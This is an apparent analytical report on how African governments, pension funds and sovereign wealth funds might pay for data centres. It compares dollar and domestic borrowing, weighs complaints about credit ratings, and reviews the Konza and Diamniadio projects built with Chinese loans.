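| Loan | Interest rate | Cost if the dollar rises 5 per cent a year | Cost if the dollar rises 15 per cent a year |
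|---|---|---|---|
| Concessional loan in dollars | 2 per cent | 7 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Dollar bond | 9 per cent | 14 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Domestic bond | 12 per cent | 12 per cent | 12 per cent |

The dollar bond has a lower interest rate than the domestic one, but it costs more once the dollar rises by about 3 per cent a year. The concessional loan stays cheaper than the domestic bond until the dollar rises by almost 10 per cent a year. A government with no access to concessional money would therefore often do better to borrow at home for a site with local customers.

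Domestic debt has risks too. Much of it is short-term. A government that pays for a data centre with one-year bills has to sell new bills every year until it repays the debt, and in a bad year it might not find buyers. The buyers are mostly local banks, whose lending to governments has nearly doubled in a decade to about 20 per cent of their assets, according to Chui and Gambacorta. Banks tend to lend less to firms when they lend more to the state, so borrowing at home to build a data centre could reduce credit to the companies the government hoped would use it.

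If a government can't repay its domestic debt, the losses fall on the country's own banks, pension savers and households. The government can restructure this debt more easily than foreign debt because its own laws usually govern it, but the people who lose money are also its voters.

### When is a loan worth taking?

Borrowing for a project makes the budget stronger if the project brings in more for the state than the interest on the loan. The income can come directly, as profit from the data centre, or indirectly, as tax on economic growth that the data centre causes. As a formula, with everything measured per year:

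profit to the state + (tax share × extra national output) > interest

The tax share is the part of each extra dollar of output that the government collects. Profit here means what is left after paying running costs and setting aside money to replace worn-out equipment.

The next table applies the test to a loan of $100 million. The figures are invented, but the strong borrower pays roughly the interest rate that Morocco did in 2025, and the weak one pays a little more than Kenya did. In both countries, the data centre makes a profit of $3 million a year.

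| | Strong borrower | Weak borrower | Weak borrower, concessional loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Tax share | 25 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Interest not covered by profit | $2m | $7m | none |
| Extra output needed each year | $8m | $70m | none |

The weak borrower pays twice the interest but needs almost nine times as much growth. This is partly because of the higher interest rate, and partly because it collects so little tax that firms and households keep most of the benefit of any growth. A government might decide that their gain justifies the loan, but it does not help the finance ministry make the payments.

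A slow start makes the test much harder to pass. If the data centre loses $5 million a year while it has too few customers, the strong borrower needs $40 million of extra output a year and the weak one $150 million. If the site fills quickly and clears $12 million a year, both borrowers pass without any extra output. But a private company would then probably be willing to build it, and the state would not need to borrow.

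Supporters of borrowing can reasonably reply that it would take little growth to cover $70 million. IMF economists estimate that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's output over the next decade, according to Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026). In a $100 billion economy, that would be $4 billion a year by the end of the decade. The weak borrower would break even if its data centre accounted for just under 2 per cent of that gain.

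But the IMF's estimate depends on better electricity, internet access and digital skills, and without them the gain could be negligible. A government that borrowed only for the data centre could not count on that gain. Its estimate of the gain should also exclude any growth that firms would have achieved anyway by renting computing power abroad. The interest starts at once, while most of the growth would come years later, when the first chips may already need replacing.

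By this test, Morocco can borrow for a well-run data centre without needing much from the wider economy. A country with Kenya's borrowing costs and a low tax take should look for concessional finance or a private owner, and wait if it finds neither. A government that is renegotiating its debts may have to delay even a project that passes the test, because lenders will ask why it is building a data centre when it says it can't repay them.

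### ECA's report on debt, a day earlier

In Tangier on 1 April 2026, one day before it released the technology report, ECA launched a report listed among its publications as *Assessment of governance of public debt in Africa*. At the launch, Karingi argued that how African governments manage their debt matters more than how much they borrow.

ECA found that over 40 per cent of African countries spend more on servicing debt than on health, according to ECA's *Africa urged to strengthen debt governance through data and technology* (2026). It also found that governments' records of what they owe are fragmented and incomplete, and that weak coordination and oversight undermine fiscal discipline. ECA recommends three changes:

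- Ministries, debt offices and other institutions should coordinate better.
- Governments should bring their debt records together in one transparent system.
- They should borrow for purposes that match their national development priorities.

Karingi's claim is partly right. Two governments with equal debts can be in very different positions if one borrowed for a busy port and the other for an empty stadium. But the amount of debt also matters, because a government that already spends half its tax revenue on interest has little room for new loans, however well it keeps its records.

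ECA's two reports are compatible in principle, since neither opposes borrowing for something useful. But ECA's advice to borrow in line with national priorities is a weak test for data centres, because ECA has also urged governments to include them in their national plans alongside water and energy. A government that did so would pass the test without having shown that its data centre would earn anything. ECA's announcement of the debt report mentions no minimum expected return for projects financed by borrowing.

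ECA's advice on debt records would be more useful to a finance minister. Some of a government's largest commitments to a data centre, such as a guarantee on a power contract or the yearly payments that Microsoft and G42 wanted Kenya to promise, may never appear as loans. If different ministries hold the records, nobody in government may know the total until several commitments fall due together. A treasury that followed ECA's advice would list these commitments before signing another one.

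The African Development Bank's position is close to ECA's. In its November outlook it called for stronger debt management, more productive use of borrowed money and quicker relief for countries already in distress, allAfrica reports. In October the World Bank urged African governments to embrace AI to raise productivity and create jobs, according to *World Bank raises Africa's 2026 growth forecast, urges AI investments* (2026). But a country can use AI widely without borrowing to build data centres.

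### Do credit ratings overcharge Africa?

ECA's remedy for high interest rates is fairer credit ratings. Private agencies, the largest of which are S&P, Moody's and Fitch, grade borrowers on their ability and willingness to repay. Investors demand more interest from borrowers with lower grades, and many pension funds and insurers are not allowed to buy bonds below a certain grade.

ECA and many African leaders think credit rating agencies grade the continent too harshly. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has also called for reform, pointing out that African countries pay on average about four times as much to borrow as the United States. The UN Development Programme estimated in 2023 that less subjective ratings could save African countries up to $74.5 billion, counting excess interest and loans they had missed out on.

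Lending to Zambia is riskier than lending to the United States, so Guterres's comparison does not show that ratings are unfair. A fair test would compare African governments with others in a similar financial position. IMF economists did this in 2023 and found that governments in sub-Saharan Africa paid more to borrow than their peers. They linked much of the difference to less transparent budgets, larger informal economies, less developed financial systems and weaker public institutions. On that evidence, there is an African premium, but bias may account for only a small part of it. The Development Programme's figure is harder to rely on because it depends on a judgement about what an unbiased rating would have been.

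The rating agencies reply that they apply the same criteria everywhere, and they can point to defaults by Zambia in 2020, Ghana in 2022 and Ethiopia in 2023. They also raise African ratings. In June 2026, Fitch raised South Africa from BB− to BB, citing its record of careful budgeting. The new rating is two steps below the level that many cautious investors require.

ECA's debt report partly supports the credit rating agencies. ECA found that governments' records of their own debts are incomplete, which gives an analyst in London or New York good reason to assume that they owe more than the records show. Governments could remove that reason by publishing full accounts of their debts, without waiting for the agencies to change.

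A fairer credit rating would strengthen the case for a data centre, but a small improvement in tax collection could help slightly more. If an upgrade cut the weak borrower's interest rate in the table from 10 to 9 per cent, the extra output it needs would fall from $70 million to $60 million a year. If it instead raised its tax share from 10 to 12 per cent, it would need $58 million. This supports the ministers' decision in Tangier to put domestic revenue first.

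African governments have backed their own agency, the Africa Credit Rating Agency. It was formally launched in Port Louis, Mauritius, on 7 October 2026, although some accounts date the launch to January. *Opening remarks by Mr. Claver Gatete* (Gatete, 2026), which Morsy read at the ceremony, called the launch a milestone in Africa's "long quest for greater fairness in the international financial system". The speech credits the head of the African Peer Review Mechanism, an African Union body through which governments assess one another, with coordinating the work that led to the launch.

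The new agency could be useful if it knows local conditions better than its foreign rivals. This may be easiest to achieve with debt in local currencies, which is bought mainly by African banks and pension funds. Foreign investors will take longer to persuade, because they will want to see the agency give low grades to some of the governments that helped to create it, and many funds' rules refer to the established agencies by name. Until those investors accept its grades, a better rating from the new agency will not lower the interest rate on a dollar bond for a data centre.

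## Could pension funds and sovereign wealth funds pay?

Pension funds could pay for some African data centres, especially in South Africa, which holds most of the continent's retirement savings. Other countries have much smaller savings, and their governments have often already borrowed a large part of them. Sovereign wealth funds could contribute less than their total assets suggest, because about 70 per cent of those assets belong to two funds that could not easily spend them. Both kinds of fund are better suited to financing a finished building with customers than AI chips that may be out of date in five years.

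### Two trillion dollars or four?

The Africa Finance Corporation's *Africa Strengthens Foundations to Lead Its Own Financing* (2026) put Africa's domestic capital, excluding commercial banks, at over $2 trillion. A month later, the African Development Bank's *Africa's Growth Holds Firm Amid Global Turbulence, Says 2026 African Economic Outlook* (2026) put the figure for "institutional investors" at about $4 trillion, with less than 2.7 per cent of it in African infrastructure and productive sectors.

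Commercial banks seem to account for most of the difference. *Africa's 'idle trillions' are already hard at work* (Simons, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, divides the money by holder. The table follows that breakdown but uses the Corporation's figure for central bank reserves, which includes gold.

| Holder | Assets | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial banks | $2,100bn | Deposits, many of which customers can withdraw at any time |
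| Pension funds | $613bn | Workers' retirement incomes |
| Central banks | $530bn | Paying for imports and supporting the currency |
| Insurers | $441bn | Paying policyholders' claims |
| Public development banks | $276bn | Loans for development |
| Sovereign wealth funds | $164bn | The state's own savings |

The total is $4.1 trillion with commercial banks and just over $2 trillion without them. Pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds, the three types of investor that the Development Bank's announcement mentions, together have only about $1.2 trillion. The announcement is so unclear that Adigun (2026), in *Africa can save $299 billion yearly through efficient public investment*, took the $4 trillion to be money held by investors worldwide.

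The African Development Bank's *African Economic Outlook 2026* (2026), the full report behind the announcement, gives a third total of $485 billion for pension and sovereign wealth funds. This total appears to leave out many private pension funds. It includes only $198 billion for South Africa, although the same report puts all South African pension assets at $345.7 billion in 2023.

The 2.7 per cent figure may come from the report's data on pension funds. At the end of 2020, pension funds in selected African countries held between zero and about 2.7 per cent of their money in "alternative" assets, a category that includes infrastructure, housing funds and unlisted companies. If so, the announcement took an old figure, the highest among a few countries' pension funds, and applied it to a $4 trillion total that mostly consists of money those funds don't hold.

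Much of either total could not pay for a data centre. A central bank that spent its reserves on one might run short of dollars for fuel and medicine. Simons estimates that only about $300 billion could plausibly move to other uses. The total can also grow without anyone saving more. It rose from $1.6 trillion to $2 trillion in a year partly because gold became more expensive, according to *Africa's capital surges 25% to $2 trillion in 2025* (Adigun, 2026).

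### Most pension savings are South African

Data centres would need only a small part of Africa's $613 billion in pension savings. At $11.3 million per MW, excluding AI chips, the 238 MW under construction would cost about $2.7 billion, which is less than half of 1 per cent of those savings.

But the savings are often in a different country from the proposed data centre. South Africa has roughly 70 per cent of the continent's pension assets, Kenya about 4 per cent and Nigeria about 6 per cent, according to Simons. The Nigerian share looks too high, since the country's pension regulator reported assets of about $22 billion in March 2026, or 3.6 per cent of the continent's total. The next table uses the regulator's figure for Nigeria and Simons's shares for the rest.

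| Country | Pension assets | A $400 million AI data centre as a share |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | $430bn | 0.1 per cent |
| Kenya | $25bn | 1.6 per cent |
| Nigeria | $22bn | 1.8 per cent |
| Average of some 40 others | $3bn | 13 per cent |

The last row makes the pension systems of most of those 40 countries look larger than they are, because it includes Morocco, Botswana and Namibia, which have large ones for their size. At the end of 2023, pension assets were 103.6 per cent of GDP in Namibia and 1.3 per cent in Mozambique, according to the OECD's *The role of insurance companies and pension funds as institutional investors*.

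Cross-border investment would suit the shared regional data centres that ECA favours, but national rules often prevent it. Egypt bars its pension funds from holding foreign assets, Uganda bars investment outside East Africa and Mozambique caps foreign holdings at 10 per cent. Botswana's funds are freer and had 62 per cent of their money abroad in 2022, but funds that can buy American shares may see little reason to invest in a data centre elsewhere in Africa.

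### Governments have already borrowed much of it

The OECD reports that at the end of 2023, government securities made up 81 per cent of private pension investments in Ghana, over 79 per cent of pension fund investments in Uganda and 47.5 per cent of pension assets in Kenya. In Nigeria the share fell from 64.9 per cent in 2023 to 58 per cent in March 2026, according to the *Pension Industry Information Dashboard* (2026) of the National Pension Commission (PenCom), the country's regulator. Simons gives 77 per cent for April, which is close to the total for federal securities and company shares combined.

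The money Nigerian pension funds lend the federal government already pays for salaries, schools and sometimes roads. If the funds moved 5 per cent of their assets into data centres, they would have about 1.5 trillion naira ($1.1 billion) to spend, which would nearly cover three AI data centres at $400 million each. But if they raised it by cutting their holdings of federal securities, the government would lose about 9 per cent of what the funds now lend it. It could offer other buyers higher interest, borrow abroad or spend less.

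Simons calculates that a shift of 10 percentage points across Africa's big pension systems would free about $30 billion on paper but provide only $16 billion in new money, because governments would borrow again from the same savers. Governments can depend heavily on these savers. After protests in 2024 forced Kenya's government to drop a bill to raise taxes, it borrowed domestically instead, and outstanding Treasury bonds grew by about 688 billion shillings in nine months.

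Pension funds also have new money to invest. Nigerian workers and employers paid in 559 billion naira in the first quarter of 2026, or about $410 million, enough for one AI data centre. Funds could invest this money without selling bonds they already hold, but the government may be counting on it to buy the next bonds it issues. Funds could instead draw on their bank deposits and similar short-term holdings, which make up almost 9 per cent of Nigerian pension assets, but banks would then have less to lend.

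The effect on state debt is smaller if the government would otherwise have built the data centre itself. Suppose it planned to fund the project by selling 500 billion naira of bonds to pension funds. If the funds pay for the data centre directly instead, they lend the government 500 billion naira less, but it also needs to borrow 500 billion naira less.

### The legal limits are rarely the obstacle

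South Africa has the most generous rules. A 2022 amendment to Regulation 28, which limits what the country's pension funds may own, lets them put up to 45 per cent of their assets, or more than $190 billion, in infrastructure. The country's largest pension fund has only about 1 per cent of its money in infrastructure, according to Simons, although it is also heavily exposed to infrastructure operators such as Eskom, the troubled state power company. The fund is raising its limit on foreign investment to depend less on South Africa.

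Nigeria's pension regulator, PenCom, used to cap pension funds' investment in infrastructure and private equity (stakes in unlisted companies) at 5 per cent. Nairametrics' *Nigeria to expand pension investment scope in infrastructure and private equity* (2025) reported that PenCom planned to raise the cap and wanted to relax a rule requiring infrastructure funds to put at least 60 per cent of their money into Nigerian projects. Relaxing that rule could make a shared data centre elsewhere in West Africa easier to finance. PenCom published its revised rules on 24 September 2025, according to theGBJournal's *Key highlights of the revised Pension investment regulation* (2025).

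Less than five months later, PenCom had to amend the regulations because pension funds could not find enough qualifying alternative assets to use the new limits and were left with excess cash, according to its *Addendum to the Revised Regulations on Investment of Pension Fund Assets* (2026). In July, it let funds buy a broader range of securities for two years, again because they had too few options at home, according to *PenCom Broadens Investment Window for PFAs Amid Limited Domestic Options, Operational Constraints* (Francis and Emejo, 2026).

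Nigerian pension funds had 292 billion naira in infrastructure funds in early 2026, according to Nairametrics. That is about 1 per cent of their assets and a little over $200 million, less than El Youssefi's lowest estimate for one small AI data centre. But the total rose by 48 per cent in the year to October 2025, and holdings of corporate infrastructure bonds more than doubled to 36.6 billion naira, according to *Pension funds in infrastructure grows by 48.1% to N262.6bn* (Egwuatu, 2026).

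High returns elsewhere are one reason the share is still so small. Tokede (2026) argues in *Amid Attractive Yields, PFAs Exposure in Stocks, FGN Securities now 73.9%* that these returns keep drawing pension managers towards stocks and government securities. The value of the funds' listed stocks rose by 49 per cent to 5.9 trillion naira in the first half of 2026, according to Arise News' *PFAs equities, government securities exposure falls to N23.31tn*. A manager who can earn high returns on stocks that are easy to sell has little reason to spend months assessing an investment in a data centre.

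Kenya's limits are tighter. According to the OECD, at the end of 2023 its pension schemes could put up to 10 per cent of their assets into private investment funds, a common route into infrastructure, and could not make loans. They had 37.3 per cent of their money in "other" assets, but that category includes land, buildings and some insurance contracts, so the figure does not show how much infrastructure they own.

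The African Development Bank says Kenya has since widened what its funds may buy but still has few projects ready for them. Kenya had 1,027 pension schemes in 2023, and if they share $25 billion, they average about $24 million each. A scheme of that size could not buy much of a $400 million data centre or afford engineers to inspect one. KEPFIC, a consortium mentioned in Infrastructure News' *Africa's Institutional Capital is Powering the Next Wave of Infrastructure Growth*, lets Kenyan schemes pool their money for infrastructure and so share the cost of expert advice.

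Raising the limits further would probably achieve little in South Africa or Nigeria, where funds seem to use only a fraction of what the current limits allow. Kenya may gain more, particularly if its funds could lend directly to projects.

### How a pension fund could invest in a data centre

A pension fund can buy bonds that a data centre's owner lists on a stock exchange. The bonds pay fixed interest, and the fund can try to sell them if it needs cash. A guarantee from a financially stronger institution can make them safer. The pension fund can also put money into an infrastructure fund, whose managers spread it across many projects and charge a fee. A large pension fund can buy a direct stake in the data centre, which can gain or lose more than a bond.

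Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and its owner raises $60 million from bonds and $40 million from shares. If the site is later worth only $70 million, the bondholders can still get all their money back, but the shareholders lose $30 million of their $40 million. A cautious pension fund would therefore usually start with the bonds.

A pension fund would also prefer to wait until the data centre is open before investing. A data centre earns nothing during construction, and it may open late or cost more than planned. If government bonds pay 12 per cent, $10 million in bonds grows to $12.5 million in two years. If the fund puts the $10 million into construction instead, it has to make up that $2.5 million later, and more if the opening slips by a year, as it did at Cassava's site in Cape Town. The OECD says many pension funds also lack staff who can judge construction plans.

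Banks, companies or development lenders could pay for construction, and pension funds could buy them out once customers are paying. The first investors could then use their money to build something else. The African Development Bank recommends this kind of refinancing. It would help data centres more than most infrastructure because they may take years to fill, but someone would still have to take the early risk. A pension fund that invests at the later stage should also expect a lower return.

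The chips are harder to finance this way because they may have only three years of useful life left by the time an AI data centre has two years of reliable income. Pension funds could finance the building alone, but someone else would then have to cover more than half the cost of a typical AI data centre.

Some African pension funds already invest in infrastructure other than AI. Zambia's National Pension Scheme Authority has bought stakes in transport and energy projects alongside development lenders. South Africa's Public Investment Corporation, which manages most of the pension savings of government employees, has put some into Africa50, an infrastructure investor. African pension funds also own shares in the Africa Finance Corporation, according to Bizcommunity's *Africa fails to fund big projects despite surge in local capital* (2026). Through investors like these two, pension funds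 can own a small part of many projects without choosing each one.

An AI data centre is a less familiar investment. Cassava opened its first in 2026, so trustees (the people who run a pension fund for its members) do not yet have several years of accounts to examine.

### Sovereign wealth funds

Estimates of African sovereign wealth vary almost as much as those of pension savings. The African Development Bank counts 24 funds in 20 countries with about $111 billion, down from $174 billion in 2013, while the Africa Finance Corporation puts the total at $164 billion. Libya may explain part of the difference, because the Development Bank values the Libyan fund at $38.8 billion in one chapter and $68 billion in another.

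Little of this is available for data centres. Even at the lower value, Libya's fund is the largest on the continent, but UN sanctions have frozen most of it since 2011. Ethiopia's is second, at $38.5 billion. It seems to be the holding company that the government set up in 2022 to manage state-owned firms and prepare them for privatisation, so it would have to sell companies, or borrow against them, to raise cash. The other 22 funds hold about $34 billion in total, an average of $1.5 billion each. One $400 million data centre would use more than a quarter of an average fund.

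How a sovereign wealth fund may invest depends on why the state created it. Many African funds exist to support the budget when oil or mineral revenue falls, or to save for future generations. They mostly hold foreign shares and bonds. This makes sense because an oil-exporting government needs cash within weeks when the oil price drops. It could sell American bonds in that time, but probably not a data centre, whose local customers might also be cutting their spending because of the lower oil price.

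A fund with a development mandate has more freedom. Nigeria's Sovereign Investment Authority has $2.4 billion and keeps separate pots for stabilisation, future generations and infrastructure, so a failed infrastructure project cannot drain the other two. As of 2025, the infrastructure pot had put more than $402 million into technology and health projects in Nigeria, according to the Development Bank. Elsewhere the Bank describes 15 projects worth over $500 million, or about $33 million each on average, which attracted more than $1 billion from other investors. At that scale, the fund could take a useful share of a small ordinary data centre but could hardly pay for a large AI one alone.

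Morocco's state investment fund is one of the public bodies studying how to finance the Dakhla data centre complex. At 500 MW, the buildings and their power and cooling equipment would cost about $5.7 billion. Nigeria's entire fund would cover less than half of that, so a project this large would need foreign investors even if the state fund were eager to invest.

Governments are still creating new funds. Botswana, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eswatini, Kenya and Nigeria's Oyo State all set one up in 2025. Eswatini hopes to start with $275 million, roughly the cost of one small AI data centre. Oyo State has committed $6 million towards a target of $100 million. A new fund that spent all its first money on a single data centre would have no savings for a bad year and no other investments to offset the loss if the project failed.

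### What savers could gain

Retirement savings can stay invested for decades. Three-quarters of the Nigerians who opened a retirement account in the first quarter of 2026 were under 40, according to PenCom. A data centre building might take 15 years to repay its cost, which is too long for many bank loans but within those savers' working lives.

Savers may also need something better than government bonds. The OECD reports that, after inflation, Nigerian pension funds lost 10.8 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, and Ghana's lost 22.7 per cent in 2022. A data centre that raises its prices with inflation might protect savings better, though it could lose money for a year or two while old contracts run out.

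Pension funds also avoid much of the currency risk of a dollar loan. Nigerian funds, for example, collect contributions and pay pensions in naira, so a data centre that earns naira suits them, although its owner will still need dollars to buy new chips.

But borrowing from local funds is expensive. Nigeria's pension funds earned between 15.7 and 25.1 per cent a year over the three years to March 2026, before inflation, according to PenCom. Repaying a $100 million building loan over 15 years takes $13.1 million a year at 10 per cent interest and $17.9 million at 16 per cent. If the naira stays stable, a dollar loan might cost the data centre less.

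The African Development Bank calculates that pension funds in the six largest markets could provide $1.7 trillion by 2050 if they moved an additional 1 per cent of their assets each year into long-term domestic investments. The Bank expects those funds to have $7.3 trillion by then, so $1.7 trillion would be almost a quarter of their assets. The leading Canadian and Australian pension funds have only 10 to 11 per cent in infrastructure, according to Simons. The comparison is rough because the Bank's figure also includes housing and climate projects, but African savers would be taking on far more of these assets than the Bank's word "marginal" suggests.

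### What savers could lose

Pension fund trustees have a legal duty to invest in the interest of their members, and a data centre that is good for the country can still be a bad investment for those members. The African Development Bank accepts that this duty comes first, and says a predictable income that keeps up with inflation suits pensioners better than simply a higher return.

Many pension savers cannot afford losses. In the first quarter of 2026, 8,609 Nigerian retirees withdrew all their savings as a lump sum because their balances were too small to provide even a third of the minimum wage, according to PenCom. They received about 1.4 million naira each, or roughly $1,000. Simons notes that fewer than one in five elderly Africans receive any pension. If a pension fund pays for a data centre, the whole country might share the benefits of success, but the minority with pensions bears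 the loss if it fails.

Supporters can reply that government bonds also put savers at risk, as the losses in Ghana and Nigeria show. A data centre could spread that risk if most of its customers were banks and phone companies, but not much if the state was the main customer or had guaranteed the project. Simons makes this objection to infrastructure in general. He estimates that, under African conditions, a standard model for balancing risk and return would put about 85 per cent of a fund in government bonds and less than 3 per cent in infrastructure. The estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions, but the objection is sound. In Kenya, Microsoft and G42 wanted a contract with yearly payments from the government, so a pension fund that invested in the project would have relied on the same treasury that repays its bonds.

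A fund may also need its money back sooner than a data centre can return it. Nigerian savers can switch pension managers once a year, and almost 20,000 did so in the last quarter of 2025, taking 153 billion naira with them. That is more than half of what the industry had in infrastructure funds. A manager with too much money in data centres might have to sell bonds and shares to pay those who leave, which would leave the remaining savers with an even larger part of their money in data centres. This risk is small when data centres make up 1 or 2 per cent of a fund's assets, but it could be serious at 20 per cent.

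Political pressure is more dangerous because it can push trustees into projects they would otherwise refuse. The Development Bank suggests that governments could consider minimum levels of domestic investment, within prudent limits. South Africa has moved away from a similar idea, "prescribed assets", according to Simons. TheCable's *AFC says Africa’s $1.1trn institutional capital should be deployed to finance infrastructure* reports that the Africa Finance Corporation cited Nigeria in 2025 as an example of attracting more pension money without rigid quotas. The corporation invests in infrastructure, so it would gain from more pension money.

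Nigeria's approach is safer for savers. If trustees are free to refuse, a government that wants their money for a data centre has to show them customers under contract, a reliable power supply and a higher return than its own bonds offer. A quota would let the government raise the money without showing any of this.

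## How have African data centres been paid for so far?

Companies and foreign investors seem to have paid for most African data centres, often with loans from development banks. Several governments have also built their own, mainly for public records. Kenya and Senegal built theirs with Chinese loans that paid Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. Both opened, but Kenya's loses money, and public bodies in Senegal were slow to move their data to the new centre. The clearest success so far is a private one, Cassava's AI data centre in Cape Town, which filled within months.

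### Konza: a cheap loan and too few paying customers

Konza is a planned technology city about 60 kilometres from Nairobi. In 2017, Huawei and Kenya's technology ministry proposed a national data centre there, along with a government network, security cameras and traffic systems, and signed a contract that June. In April 2019, Kenya borrowed 1.225 billion yuan for the project from the state-owned Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank), according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.225 billion government concessional loan*. AidData is an American research group that tracks Chinese lending. The loan was worth 17 billion shillings when Kenya signed, or about $185 million in 2023 dollars.

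The terms were generous. Kenya pays fixed interest of 2 per cent, has 19.5 years to repay and owed no principal for the first seven. In return, Kenya had to spend the loan on the Huawei contract and could not use it to hire a cheaper builder.

The first phase of the data centre was ready in July 2020, and Kenya expected to finish the whole project by June 2022. By then Kenya had drawn only about half the loan. The state authority that runs Konza did not take over the data centre until June 2025, eight years after the contract. The first repayment was due on 31 March 2026, two days before ECA released its report in Tangier. AidData lists the loan in two debt restructuring agreements, which may have changed the repayment schedule.

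The data centre earned 126.8 million shillings in the year to June 2025 and had administration costs of 188.1 million, according to the Kenyan Office of the Auditor-General's *Konza Technopolis Development Authority Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026). Revenue would have to rise by almost half to cover those costs. The auditor questioned the pricing strategy and whether the country was getting value for money.

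These figures leave out the debt. At the exchange rate when Kenya signed, interest on the full loan is 340 million shillings a year. If Kenya repays the principal in equal instalments until September 2038, it owes another 1.3 billion shillings a year. In the first year, interest and principal together come to about 13 times what the data centre earned. The comparison is a little unfair, because the loan also paid for the cameras, the traffic systems and 23,000 virtual desktops (office computers whose software runs on central servers). But those earn little or nothing either, and the auditor lists unused virtual desktop equipment among the problems unresolved from the previous year.

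A lower interest rate would not have solved this, because even at zero interest Kenya would owe 1.3 billion shillings a year, ten times what the project's main source of income brings in.

The Konza authority appears to have moved 96 government services onto the site, against a target of 60, but the Auditor-General found customers on the authority's lists who did not appear in its revenue records. Some of them may be using the service free, or the authority may not be billing them. If ministries are getting a useful service for nothing, the data centre is worth more to Kenya than its accounts show, but the Treasury still has to repay China Eximbank from other funds.

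In an earlier audit, Kenya's Auditor-General questioned 4.4 billion shillings that the Chinese lender had paid directly to Huawei without supporting documents, according to Mwanaspoti's *Audit flags Sh4.4bn Konza smart city job payment*. That is about a quarter of the loan. When a lender pays the builder directly, the money can't go missing inside a ministry, but the borrower may end up repaying bills that nobody in its government has verified.

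Kenya now wants an investor to finance and expand the data centre, run it for a fixed period and then return it to the state. Its public-private partnership unit approved a proposal for this in December 2025. TechTrendsKE's *Konza's Data Centre Was Built for the State* attributes the change to tight public finances and growing demand for cloud services. It also notes that private operators already sell similar services in Kenya, often closer to Nairobi. An investor would have to win customers from them, and may first ask the government to commit to being a customer.

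### Two data centres at Diamniadio

Huawei built and equipped Senegal's government data centre at Diamniadio, a new town about 30 kilometres from Dakar. President Macky Sall opened it on 22 June 2021. Sall ordered the government to move all state data there, including data held abroad, according to DatacenterDynamics' *A new Government data center is being built in Senegal*.

Published figures for the data centre's cost range from $18.2 million to $150 million. DatacenterDynamics gives 46 billion CFA francs, which it converts to $18.2 million, but at the exchange rate of the time that was about $83 million. The $150 million figure, from South China Morning Post's *African nations continue to put trust in Huawei for data management*, is probably the loan for all of Smart Senegal, a programme that also included a submarine cable, police surveillance systems and public wifi. AidData's *China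 Eximbank provides RMB 1.05 billion government concessional loan* treats the data centre as part of that programme and dates the loan to February 2018.

An older loan may have paid for the building instead. In November 2015, Senegal borrowed 530 million yuan from China Eximbank for a national broadband network that included a data centre at Diamniadio, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 530 million government concessional loan*. The Georgetown Africa-China Initiative puts the project's financing at $85 million, very close to the 46 billion francs. If this loan did pay for the building, the $83 million also bought 2,565 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, and the data centre cost much less than that.

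AidData also does not know the terms of the 2015 loan. For the 2018 loan, it assumes 2 per cent interest over 20 years, with repayments from February 2023, because China Eximbank often lends on those terms. Senegalese taxpayers would struggle to find out what the data centre cost and how much the country still owes on it. ECA criticised this kind of gap in debt records in its report on public debt.

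Construction went better at Diamniadio than at Konza. The first phase of Smart Senegal finished within six months of its planned date. But according to MFWA, a West African press freedom group, public bodies were not moving their data to Diamniadio, despite Sall's order, until the journalist Fana Cissé drew attention to the problem in an investigation for the news site PressAfrik. In August 2026, five years after the opening, members of parliament were still complaining about Senegalese personal data stored abroad, allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026) reported.

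By then the government had also bought another system. In March 2026 it took delivery of a national cloud, built with technology from the Chinese company Alibaba, to host applications for that year's Youth Olympics in Dakar, according to TechAfrica News (2026). The purchase shows that a state that borrows for 20 years may have to buy again well before the loan is repaid. It does not prove that the Huawei site failed, since the Olympics may have needed something more modern.

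The African Development Bank has had a worse experience in the same town, Diamniadio, where it supported a technology park with its own data centre. The project was supposed to take five years. After more than ten years and six extensions, the park was "unfinished and not operational", according to a Bank report of 10 November 2026 described in Seneweb's *Diamniadio : la BAD fâchée par le projet de Parc des technologies numériques* (2026). Contractors had completed 86.4 per cent of the four main building contracts, but the Bank could not confirm that any of the data centre's computer equipment had arrived. It rated the project's results unsatisfactory and blamed contract management, cost overruns and repeated stoppages.

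The Bank still sees "significant potential" in the park, but wants Senegal to finish the work, find the money for the computers and adopt an operating model that can last, which should have come first. It is hard to blame Chinese finance for the disappointing results in general, because Huawei's Chinese-financed data centre at Diamniadio at least opened, while the one that a multilateral bank supported has no confirmed computers.

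### Budgets and levies

Governments can avoid lenders by paying from their budgets, but this doesn't guarantee a working data centre either. In 2009, Kenya started a backup centre for government data at Naivasha, with an original contract for 782 million shillings and 96 weeks of work. The country has since spent 2 billion shillings and the centre remains unfinished, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Sh2 billion national data hub stalled for over a decade, report reveals*, which cites an audit for 2023/24. Kenya owes no foreign bank for Naivasha, so there is no repayment date to add pressure to finish it, though Konza was late even with one.

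Botswana's 1 per cent levy on mobile phone companies, which Gaolathe described in Tangier, is a better example of public funding. The money goes into what ECA's conference bulletin calls a universal access and service fund, meant for connections where companies would not make a profit. The advantages of the levy are that it brings in income every year, adds no government debt, and lets the government stop building when the money runs out.

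The levy paid for connections, however, and would raise too little for an AI data centre. A 1 per cent levy would raise $400 million over ten years only if mobile companies had combined revenue of $4 billion a year, far more than they could earn in a country the size of Botswana. A higher levy would probably make phone data more expensive. Karingi told the ministers in Tangier that data already costs too much for many young Africans, so raising the levy to pay for computers could discourage people from going online.

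### What companies and development banks have committed

The most widely quoted totals come from the Africa Data Centres Association's 2026 economic report. Aimuengheuwa reports that cloud companies and other technology investors have committed $2.5 billion to $4 billion "in recent years", and that development banks have put in between $1.5 billion and $2 billion from 2016 onwards. Other money has come from sovereign investors, private equity and commercial banks, but the summary gives no total for it.

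The two estimates total $4 billion to $6 billion. At the association's price of $11.3 million per MW, Africa's 360 MW of active capacity would cost about $4.1 billion to build, and the 238 MW under construction would add $2.7 billion. The estimates are therefore about the right size, though easy to misread.

Investors have not necessarily spent the money they committed. Microsoft and G42 announced $1 billion for Kenya in 2024 but had not broken ground 16 months later. If the association counted that announcement, the $1 billion makes up at least a quarter of the technology investors' total.

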